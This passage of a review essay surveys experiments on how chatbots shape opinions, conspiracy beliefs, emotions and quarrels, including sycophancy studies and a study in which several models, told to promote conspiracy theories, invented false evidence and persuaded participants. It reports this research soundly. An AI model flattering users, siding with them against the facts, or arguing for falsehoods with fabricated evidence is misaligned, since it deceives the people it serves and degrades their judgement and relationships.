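These figures count movement in either direction, so part of the change in people's views comes from inconsistent answers. People who chatted changed their views little more than those who read a statement. The chatbot moved toward the user's view more than the user moved toward the chatbot's, and it moved further when it had information about who the user was. Both were most likely to change stance after the user told a personal story. A chatbot that starts out opposing the user may therefore oppose them much less by the end of a long conversation.

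### Chatbots with no side to take

Most people use chatbots that have no instructions to argue or agree with them. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with such chatbots to deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups, and questioning competing experts.

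The team took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and rules for chatbots. Each of the 4,088 participants talked with one of six models from different companies. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

These conversations changed people's minds. On the questions about American policy, the average person's answer moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average shifts were usually in the same direction as in the polls. But while the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, the conversations barely changed it (+0.03 points, well within what chance could produce). The spread of opinion rose by about 0.1 points, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The six models had very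 similar effects.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have prevented the chatbots from narrowing the gap, but they did not test this. Poll participants also met people who disagreed with them, heard from experts and spent much longer on the issues than chatbot users did. Because the team did not randomly assign people to a poll or a chatbot, the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

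Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a default style of advice across a much wider range of questions, few of them political. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give a stranger, how much to invest in the stock market, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. After reading about each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, decided after talking for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or decided after talking to a version that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

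The ChatGPT-like version was clearly sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 percent supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree and flatter in all 30 tasks. Yet it reduced the gap between the final choices of people with opposite leanings, which was 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The extra-sycophantic version raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 percent, and the gap was then about the same as without a chatbot.

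The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginal evidence of widening measured how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen.

Conlon and Schwardmann put the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every one offered more support than opposition, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the chatbot in the experiment, so an unusually balanced chatbot doesn't explain the surprising result. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

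Users also rated the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and enjoyable. This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people prefer agreement, because their participants were comparing an agreeing chatbot with one that challenged them. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots already provide. If so, the commercial pressure that worries Brady and Finkel would discourage companies from making chatbots more argumentative, but wouldn't push them towards more flattery.

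### Assistants that finish the sentence

A writing assistant can influence opinion without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. 500 independent readers judged that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and the participants' answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

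Later experiments by some of the same researchers used more divisive topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the results, which appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote. If someone began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view," the AI assistant might complete it with a constitutional argument for abolition. Afterwards, people who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who had written alone.

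The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions. This group is not random, because participants chose what to accept, but its members were presumably less sympathetic to the assistant's side to begin with, which should make a shift harder to find. About three-quarters of participants with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A warning like the ones chatbot makers display did not protect them from the shift.

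*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the shift, though the study was not designed to establish cause and effect. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they had to consider whichever ideas the assistant suggested. Someone who rejects the constitutional argument has still spent time thinking about the Constitution, and may never get to the argument about deterrence she would have thought of herself.

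This is a shared bias, like the one in the roadworks example, so a study that measured only polarization could miss it. The assistant's slant also reaches everyone who reads the post, whether or not the writer's own opinion has changed.

### Why agreeing and default chatbots give opposite results

The table below compares the main conversational experiments by instruction. A minus sign means that people became more moderate or moved closer together.

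| Instruction | Experiment | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | +2.68 points of extremity |
| Support the user's leaning | Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | −0.03 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Take no side | Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | No significant effect |
| Take no side | Hewitt and colleagues | Before the chat | +0.03 points in the partisan gap (not significant) |
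| Take no side | Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | −0.22 standard deviations |
| Disagree | Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | −2.28 points of extremity |
| Disagree | Hruschka and Appel | Chat about firefighters | About −0.3 standard deviations of extremity |
| Persuade towards the middle | Walter, first experiment | Validating chat | −0.39 points from the middle |

The chatbots' instructions explain most of the pattern. In their first experiment, Rathje and colleagues kept the topic, model and control group the same, and changing the instruction reversed the effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also changed only the instruction between their two chatbots, and the more supportive one did not have the moderating effect. The control group explains little, since chats about pets and firefighters served as the baseline for effects in both directions.

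A chatbot that mostly supports its users can still moderate them if the considerations it offers are less one-sided than their own. Suppose someone leaning towards a generous gift has ten considerations in mind, eight in favour and two against. If a default chatbot adds six in favour and four against, she now has 14 out of 20 in favour, so the share drops from 80 to 70 percent. An extra-sycophantic chatbot that adds eight in favour and two against leaves the share at 80 percent, and one that adds ten in favour raises it to 90.

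The numbers of arguments she already had in mind are invented, but the chatbots' shares are close to those that Conlon and Schwardmann measured, and the pattern matches their results. The pattern depends on people judging by the proportion of arguments on each side. If they judged by how many more arguments their own side had, the default chatbot would have made her more extreme, because her side's surplus grows from six to eight.

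Several results suggest that the content of a conversation affects opinions more than its tone. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how far people converged than agreement was, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. Hruschka and Appel found that courtesy improved feelings towards opponents but did not increase the effect on opinions. A chatbot can therefore sound supportive throughout a conversation and still change someone's mind with a counterargument.

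Conlon and Schwardmann propose a different mechanism, in which people expect chatbots to flatter them and discount the advice accordingly. Only more sycophancy than they are used to would then push their opinions apart. They point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have paid more attention to the advice. The two explanations are compatible, and either would limit the harm predicted by models in which users take a chatbot's evidence at face value.

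Neither explanation accounts for why default chatbots narrowed the gap in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment but had no such effect on political opinions. Perhaps people have already heard most of the arguments about gun control. If the person in the example had started with 80 considerations in favour and 20 against, the default chatbot's ten considerations would have lowered the share in favour only from 80 to 78 percent. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and other decisions, or between objective and subjective ones, but this may not count against the explanation, because their participants had met every problem only minutes earlier. They suggest that sycophancy may entrench people more on questions tied to identity.

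The way researchers ask the question may also contribute. In the political experiments, people usually rated their opinion on the same scale twice, and some will have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Conlon and Schwardmann asked only for a leaning beforehand, so most participants had not yet committed to a number.

The difference between measuring a partisan gap and measuring a gap between opposite leanings is a less likely cause. If the conversations in DeliberationBench had drawn people with opposite opinions together, the overall spread of opinion should have fallen, but it rose slightly. An experiment that used the same default chatbot and the same measures for both new decisions and old political disputes would help identify the cause.

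### What happens after the conversation

None of these experiments followed an opinion from one person to the next. Hruschka and Appel came closest. Participants who talked with the courteous chatbot became more courteous towards it, but the courtesy didn't carry over when the team asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic. They were more willing than participants who had argued with the blunt chatbot to talk to someone who disagreed with them, but the team didn't observe any such conversations. Walter gave people a link for contacting their representative in Congress, but too few clicked on it to compare the groups.

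People's opinions alone may be a poor guide to what they pass on. Suppose 100 people would each have repeated a claim once. A chatbot talks ten of them out of it but makes the other 90 more certain, and those 90 repeat it 15 percent more often. Average belief in the claim has fallen, but the group now repeats it about 104 times. The agreeing chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' experiments made people more certain as well as more extreme, so researchers would need to know whether people who are more certain speak up more, and to whom.

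Payment also removes choices that matter outside the laboratory. The researchers picked the topic or the decision, and usually the chatbot, and participants had to keep talking for a set time or number of messages. Real users decide when to ask, how to phrase the question and when to stop. Someone annoyed by a disagreeing chatbot can close the window after one message, so the only people who keep talking to it may be those most open to moderating their views.

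An unfamiliar chatbot also has little chance to learn about a user in a single session. Penn State describes research in which language models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. Months of stored messages would make those views easier to infer. Walter's month-long follow-up measured how long the effect of one conversation lasted, not the effect of a month of conversations.

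Repeated use may change whom people talk to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people discussed personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to seek advice from AI as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among those with the neutral AI. If people did the same with politics, they would discuss it less with their friends, including those who disagree with them.

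## Experiments on conspiracy beliefs

Most of the questions in those political experiments have no correct answer, but conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people, often make claims that people can check. Many psychologists nevertheless thought that arguing with believers was nearly pointless, because the beliefs met a need for certainty, control or belonging.

### Answering a believer's own evidence

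*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) tested whether talking with an AI could weaken conspiracy beliefs among 2,190 Americans who held them. Each participant described a conspiracy theory in their own words and gave their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the theory into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model.

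The model could answer each person's particular evidence. Rand gives an example in Ward's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026). Some people think the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job because jet fuel can't melt steel beams. But steel loses about half its strength at 1,100 degrees Fahrenheit, so a beam can fail without melting.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. In the first, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. When the team contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, but only by about 6 points.

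A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's checked claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. When participants named real conspiracies, such as the CIA's MKUltra mind control experiments, the chatbot confirmed them, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*.

The exact figures are provisional. In mid-2026, Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* because the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The team says a corrected analysis gives results of similar size, and Science is evaluating it. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced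 the results in two experiments. Other data therefore support the immediate effect, but the two-month result depends more on the original data because most later experiments measured belief only right after the conversation.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues tested whether people had deferred to the chatbot because they think of machines as neutral. In a follow-up with 955 people, they told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points in both groups. Only 45 percent of the "expert" group described the speaker as human, but belief fell by a similar amount among those who did.

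*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested possible causes of the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by removing them one at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The effect was about as large when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform rather than persuade. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. That makes debunking easier to spread, because people can forward a message.

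Conspiracy beliefs often circulate among friends, who may undo a correction. *Just the Facts* asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to a control group, compared with 13.1 points among all participants. The experiment found no clear trend across all levels of agreement, so this difference could be due to chance. It also measured belief before participants had gone back to their friends.

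### Theories that are only days old

Debunking a conspiracy theory early can prevent retellings that later debunking can't undo, but fewer facts are available at that stage. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited believers in conspiracy theories within days of two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within a week of the attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative sample of Americans had heard claims that it was staged, and 11 percent believed them.

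Conversations with Google's Gemini lowered conspiracy belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did after each shooting, and by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, Gemini's replies relied less on facts and more on calls for caution and questions about what evidence would count.

The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations protected people against the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the Trump shooting, police caught a second would-be assassin. Among participants who had talked with the debunking chatbot, the odds of thinking the truth about him would stay hidden were about half as high. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

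In 34 conversations about Kirk, the chatbot wrongly denied that he had been murdered, probably because the model's training data ended before his death. Excluding those conversations hardly changes the results. But in a widely used chatbot, such a mistake would expose many users to the same error, and a confident denial of a public murder might itself look like a cover-up.

### The same method used to promote a theory

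In all these experiments, the chatbot argued for the better-supported side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also had a chatbot argue for the other side. They ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They told the chatbot either to debunk the theory or to promote it, and allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Fact-checking software classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

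| Model | Promotion: change in belief | Debunking: change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as OpenAI shipped it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are points on the 100-point scale, and they show no consistent advantage for the truth when a model is allowed to lie. People who talked with the version of GPT-4o that promoted conspiracy theories rated its arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the debunking version.

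Debunking and promotion changed belief in different ways that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, and promotion shifted only 7 percent that far. Promotion tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon theirs.

A second conversation, in which another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, more than reversed the effect of promotion. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended up 5.8 points lower than at the start. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the researchers had just told participants that the AI might have deceived them, and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation. People misled by a chatbot at home are unlikely to get either kind of help. The researchers also didn't check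 whether the correction lasted.

The instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking almost as strong as before. In 15 percent of the promotion conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. It often began by listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by roughly 8 points on average in the other 85 percent. In that larger group, the model mostly used true statements selectively, much like the truthful but sycophantic chatbot that Chandra and colleagues modelled. Instructing a model to make only accurate claims can't fully prevent this.

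GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused instructions to promote conspiracy theories. It tried in 21 percent of conversations, argued against the theory in 63 percent, and declined outright in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models complied in 88 to 97 percent of conversations, and between 41 and 89 percent of their supporting claims were false. All four companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not describe current products. They do show that a capable model can refuse such instructions, and that most of the companies had not ensured that theirs would.

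### What people would post

A private belief contributes to a cascade only when someone acts on it or talks about it, so the most relevant finding for cascades is about social media posts. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write one post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and to say how likely they would be to share each. Five language models scored whether the posts argued for or against the theory.

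| Conversation | Would share a post for the theory | Would share a post against it |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking, all models | −23.9 | +22.2 |
| Promotion, Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.8 (not significant) | −5.5 |
| Promotion, Grok 4 | +8.5 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Promotion, Gemini 3 Pro | +4.1 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Promotion, GPT-5.2 | −20.8 | Significant increase |

The figures are changes in the percentage of participants. Where the model did as instructed, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did, although the two had moved private belief by similar amounts. (With every conversation included, the ratio is 28 to 1, mostly because GPT-5.2 wouldn't promote the theories.)

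To see how this could affect a crowd, suppose 100 people are unsure about a theory, and 40 would post in favour of it, 15 would post against it and the rest would post nothing. Their followers would see almost three posts in favour for every one against. If everyone then talked with a debunking chatbot and posts changed as they did in the experiment, about 16 people would post in favour and 37 against, so followers would see more than twice as many posts against the theory as for it. If everyone instead talked to Claude, and Claude had been instructed to promote the theory, about 49 would post in favour and 10 against. That would change the followers' impression less, because most posts already favoured the theory.

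The starting numbers are invented, but the example shows how a moderate change in private belief can reverse what a crowd appears to think. The change also compounds with each retelling.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. Debunking had the same advantage in posts among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Someone may well still half-believe that the moon landing was faked after a conversation, but be aware of objections she would not want to face from her followers.

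Another possible explanation is that people write more cautiously the second time, which would make debunking look stronger and promotion look weaker. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group that wrote two posts without discussing the theory in between. If caution alone reduced posts favouring the theory by about 7.5 points, the effects of debunking and of promotion by Claude would be equal, at about 16 points each. Caution could also explain why the gap appeared among people whose beliefs had not moved. Control groups in earlier experiments barely changed their beliefs, but that doesn't establish that they would have written the same post twice. Starting levels matter too, because if few people had planned to post against the theory, promotion could not have reduced that number much.

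The posts were not published because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. Stated intentions to share predict real sharing to some extent, but the experiment required everyone to write something, and on most days most people would write nothing. The experiment also had no audience, whereas real posts attract likes and arguments, and a ranking algorithm may show an angry accusation to far more people than a careful retraction. Finally, all the participants were unsure about their theory, while committed believers may do much of the real posting.

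### Whether believers would use a debunking chatbot

Committed believers can change their minds when they talk to a chatbot. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested chatbots on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and those with the strongest beliefs changed their views the most. But the researchers paid participants, and the 2024 team conceded that it was "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to such a chatbot (Axios, *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024).

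The best evidence on voluntary use comes from debunkbot.com, a public version of the chatbot that the team launched with the 2024 article. Dollman (2025) found in *Debunkbot Analysis* that the site drew more than 30,000 visitors in about four months, most of whom left without finishing a conversation. Those who finished and gave their details were the people least associated with conspiracy theories. Sixty-eight percent leaned Democratic and 11.5 percent leaned Republican, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma. Some were clearly joking, including a few who claimed to believe that birds aren't real.

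Of the people in Dollman's analysis, 61 percent became less certain of their theory, 23 percent didn't change and 17 percent became more certain. The analysis had no control group, so it can't establish whether the chatbot caused these changes. The figures suggest that a website people must seek out will mostly attract the curious. About a third of respondents also refused to let researchers use their data, and the most suspicious believers were probably more likely to refuse.

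Some participants quit even though they were paid. After the Trump shooting, 32 people quit the debunking conversation and 3 quit a chat about cats and dogs, although only about twice as many had been assigned to the debunking conversation. After Kirk's murder, the corresponding numbers were 28 and 12, roughly in proportion to the group sizes.

The objection is weaker if the chatbot doesn't present itself as a debunker. *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots* tested Infobot, which offers both mainstream and alternative articles about climate change, and found that conspiracy believers were more inclined to use it than other people. This was only a stated intention, and Infobot may have appealed to them partly because it included their side.

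Debunking can also reach people who don't seek it out. The 2024 team proposed showing the chatbot to people who search for terms related to conspiracy theories. In Ward's interview, Rand suggests handing a friend who believes a conspiracy theory a phone with debunkbot.com already open, and his team has built bots that reply publicly to posts on Bluesky. But believers are much more likely to raise a theory with the ordinary chatbot they already use for recipes and emails. Rand calls the information from such products "pretty good", but says it is unclear how far they will correct users when they are also meant to please them.

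## Experiments on anger, mood and hostility

Facts can weaken a false belief, but people also pass on anger and fear, and a crowd can be furious about something true. Experiments on how emotions spread are scarcer, and the largest took place before chatbots.

### Moods in the Facebook feed

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Some users lost posts containing positive words, and others lost posts containing negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) counted the emotional words in what all these users posted that week.

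Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among those who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The average participant wrote a little under 200 words, so the largest effect amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five or six people. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues point out that even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. But they didn't study the people who read the participants' posts, so they couldn't tell whether the effect grew or faded as it spread.

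The experiment suggests that moods can spread through text, without the faces and voices that Hatfield and colleagues describe. But we can't tell from the word counts what people felt. The software marked a post as positive if it contained a positive word, so "I am not happy" would qualify. Someone whose friends seem to be having a bad week may also keep quiet about her holiday without being any sadder. People did write less when emotional posts disappeared, by 3.3 percent when the missing posts were positive and 0.3 percent when they were negative.

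Facebook treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. Verma wrote for the journal, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, that this might not have fully met the principles of informed consent.

### A small bias that grew

A chatbot can also influence how its user reads other people's moods. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people on how an AI system learns a human bias and passes it back to people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

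The team then trained an image classifier on those answers, which answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The classifier enlarged the bias because the human answers were noisy. If nothing in a picture helps predict the answer, a classifier trained to maximize accuracy should always give the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad". The classifier trained on them labeled every set "more sad". When they used correct labels with the same small bias added, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

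A new group judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. At first they showed almost no bias. By the last block of trials, they answered "more sad" 61 percent of the time before they saw the classifier's answer to that set, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. Other groups saw answers from people who had studied the first group's judgements, or saw answers with a false label.

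| Whose answers participants saw | What the team called the source | "More sad" in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | Human | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| Human | AI | 54.6% | 31.8% |
| Human | Human | No increase over time | 11.3% |

The AI's stronger bias and people's greater deference to anything called an AI both contributed. The deference can be useful. In another task, people estimated what percentage of a group of dots was moving right, and working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm influenced them as much as the accurate one, but they believed it had influenced them less.

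These experiments are good evidence that people absorb an AI's bias, but weaker evidence about moods. The participants judged sadness in photographs, and the results don't establish that they felt any sadder. The main experiment also stopped after one round of the feedback loop, without training a second classifier on the more biased answers. And chatbots learn from much more than one set of snap judgements. Still, people do ask chatbots whether a message from their boss sounds annoyed. A chatbot that slightly overestimated the hostility in such messages would give many users the same bias, and some of them would reply more sharply.

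### Advice in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, and they also tested how such advice affects quarrels. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided that they had. The 11 models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases, though rarely bluntly. In one example from Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model replied that these actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

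In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one that disapproved of what the user had done. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading products do. Its users felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with invented dilemmas. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people the advice came from a human changed the effects.

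The experiments had no group without advice, so they can't show how much the sycophantic AI hardened people and how much the disapproving one softened them. The team had considered using neutral answers as a baseline, but people often took those as approval. The lack of a no-advice group may reconcile the result with that of Conlon and Schwardmann, who compared a sycophantic chatbot with no advice and found that it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. A user could come away from an ordinary chatbot less sure of herself than if she had brooded alone, but surer than if it had criticized her.

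Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had used the disapproving AI, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had used the sycophantic one. Suppose either of two quarrelling neighbours can end the dispute by apologizing, and each decides independently. If each has a 75 percent chance of apologizing, there is about a 6 percent chance that neither does. If each has a 50 percent chance, that rises to 25 percent.

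Quarrels between groups are more sensitive to how often people admit fault, because one unrepentant member can restart them. If five households share each side of the hedge and each decides independently, the chance that all five on one side admit fault is 24 percent at the higher rate and 3 percent at the lower. Real households influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but sycophantic advice to both sides would probably help keep such a quarrel going.

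Telling people what the other side thinks might help to settle a dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's perspective less often. In one experiment in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 500 people spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot that played a typical member of the opposing party. Their estimates of that party's opinions became more accurate, and they felt warmer towards it. People whose estimates ended up more accurate also ended up warmer. Finding the chatbot informative predicted warming more strongly than finding it empathetic, though the difference could be due to chance. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people dislike their opponents partly because they misjudge what those opponents think.

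### Summaries, suggestions and extra participants

In a group discussion, an AI can change what everyone reads. In two experiments, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*) added AI summaries to discussions on simulated social media. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically increasing toxicity or negative emotion. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became more similar to the summaries.

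Less engagement could slow a cascade of anger, because there would be fewer comments to provoke people. The effect may also depend on the form of the summary. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people either a written summary of the arguments in a thread or the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages amplified social influence. They work much like the download counts in Music Lab, because a reader learns how many people hold an opinion but not why. A platform that wants to avoid herding should probably summarize the arguments and leave out the percentages.

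An AI can also help people word their messages. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) put 680 people into groups of five and gave some groups AI tools, including feedback on drafts, suggested replies and a chat assistant. The tools increased the amount people wrote but lowered the perceived quality of the discussion and had negative spillover effects on the conversation. Only 13 percent of exchanges with the chat assistant were requests for help with a reply, while 35 percent were casual chat about the topic. An optional assistant may therefore have few chances to soften an angry message before it is sent. Automatically rephrasing every message would reach more of them, but it could shift the opinions people express. Tsirtsis and colleagues found such shifts even when models were told to preserve the writer's meaning.

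Finally, some experiments add AI participants to group discussions. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss topics in nine online threads over four days, some with AI participants and some without. The share of students who received no reply fell from 63 percent to 27 percent with ordinary AI participants and to 21 percent with those given individual personas, presumably in part because some of the replies came from the AI participants. The students' own comments also became more varied. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute group chats. The paper also found a wider range of arguments, in experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people.

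An AI can thus widen a discussion by contributing new arguments and narrow one by summarizing it. We can infer little about anger from either result. In simulations based on Reddit threads, Chakraborty and colleagues found that AI comments were more positive and less toxic than human ones, but this describes the AI's own tone, and the people arguing around it may be as angry as before.

### Panic and bank runs

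In March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Much of the recent research on AI and panic concerns banks, though little of it involves a person talking to a chatbot. In a British poll, people saw AI-written headlines and posts suggesting that their money wasn't safe. Of the 500 respondents, 34 percent said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27 percent "somewhat likely", according to Tech Monitor. About 80 percent said they were likely to share the content, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

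Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports the researchers' estimate that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million in deposits. This is almost certainly too high as a forecast, because it relies on what people say they would do just after reading a fake story. Many would first check their bank's website or ask someone.

They might also ask a chatbot, which could try to reassure them. *Bank Run, Interrupted* studies reassurance by showing simulated depositors a viral post about a bank run and then various messages from their bank. The study also included a survey of 1,200 Americans, whose explanations appear in the *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”*. Some of them saw a headline in which the president or the head of the Federal Reserve called the banks stable. One respondent, who had apparently seen such a headline,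 wrote that a "news article and a tweet are no coincidence" and planned to withdraw a substantial amount. A chatbot's reassurance could backfire in the same way, by confirming that there is something to worry about.

The simulation then places 600 depositors in a network where each has eight contacts on average. After the first few rounds, a depositor's belief $b$ that the bank is in danger changes by

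$$\ln\frac{b_{t+1}}{1-b_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{b_t}{1-b_t} + s_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the share of her contacts who have withdrawn. She withdraws once $b$ passes her personal threshold, which averages 56 percent.

Suppose her belief starts at 50 percent, she has the average threshold and she learns nothing else. If two of her eight contacts have withdrawn, her belief rises to 56.2 percent and she withdraws too. If a calming message first lowers her belief to 45 percent, it rises only to 51 percent in that round and she doesn't withdraw. But her two contacts still have their money out, so her belief reaches 57 percent in the next round and she withdraws, one round later than she would have without the message. Reassuring her contacts as well might have stopped them from withdrawing.

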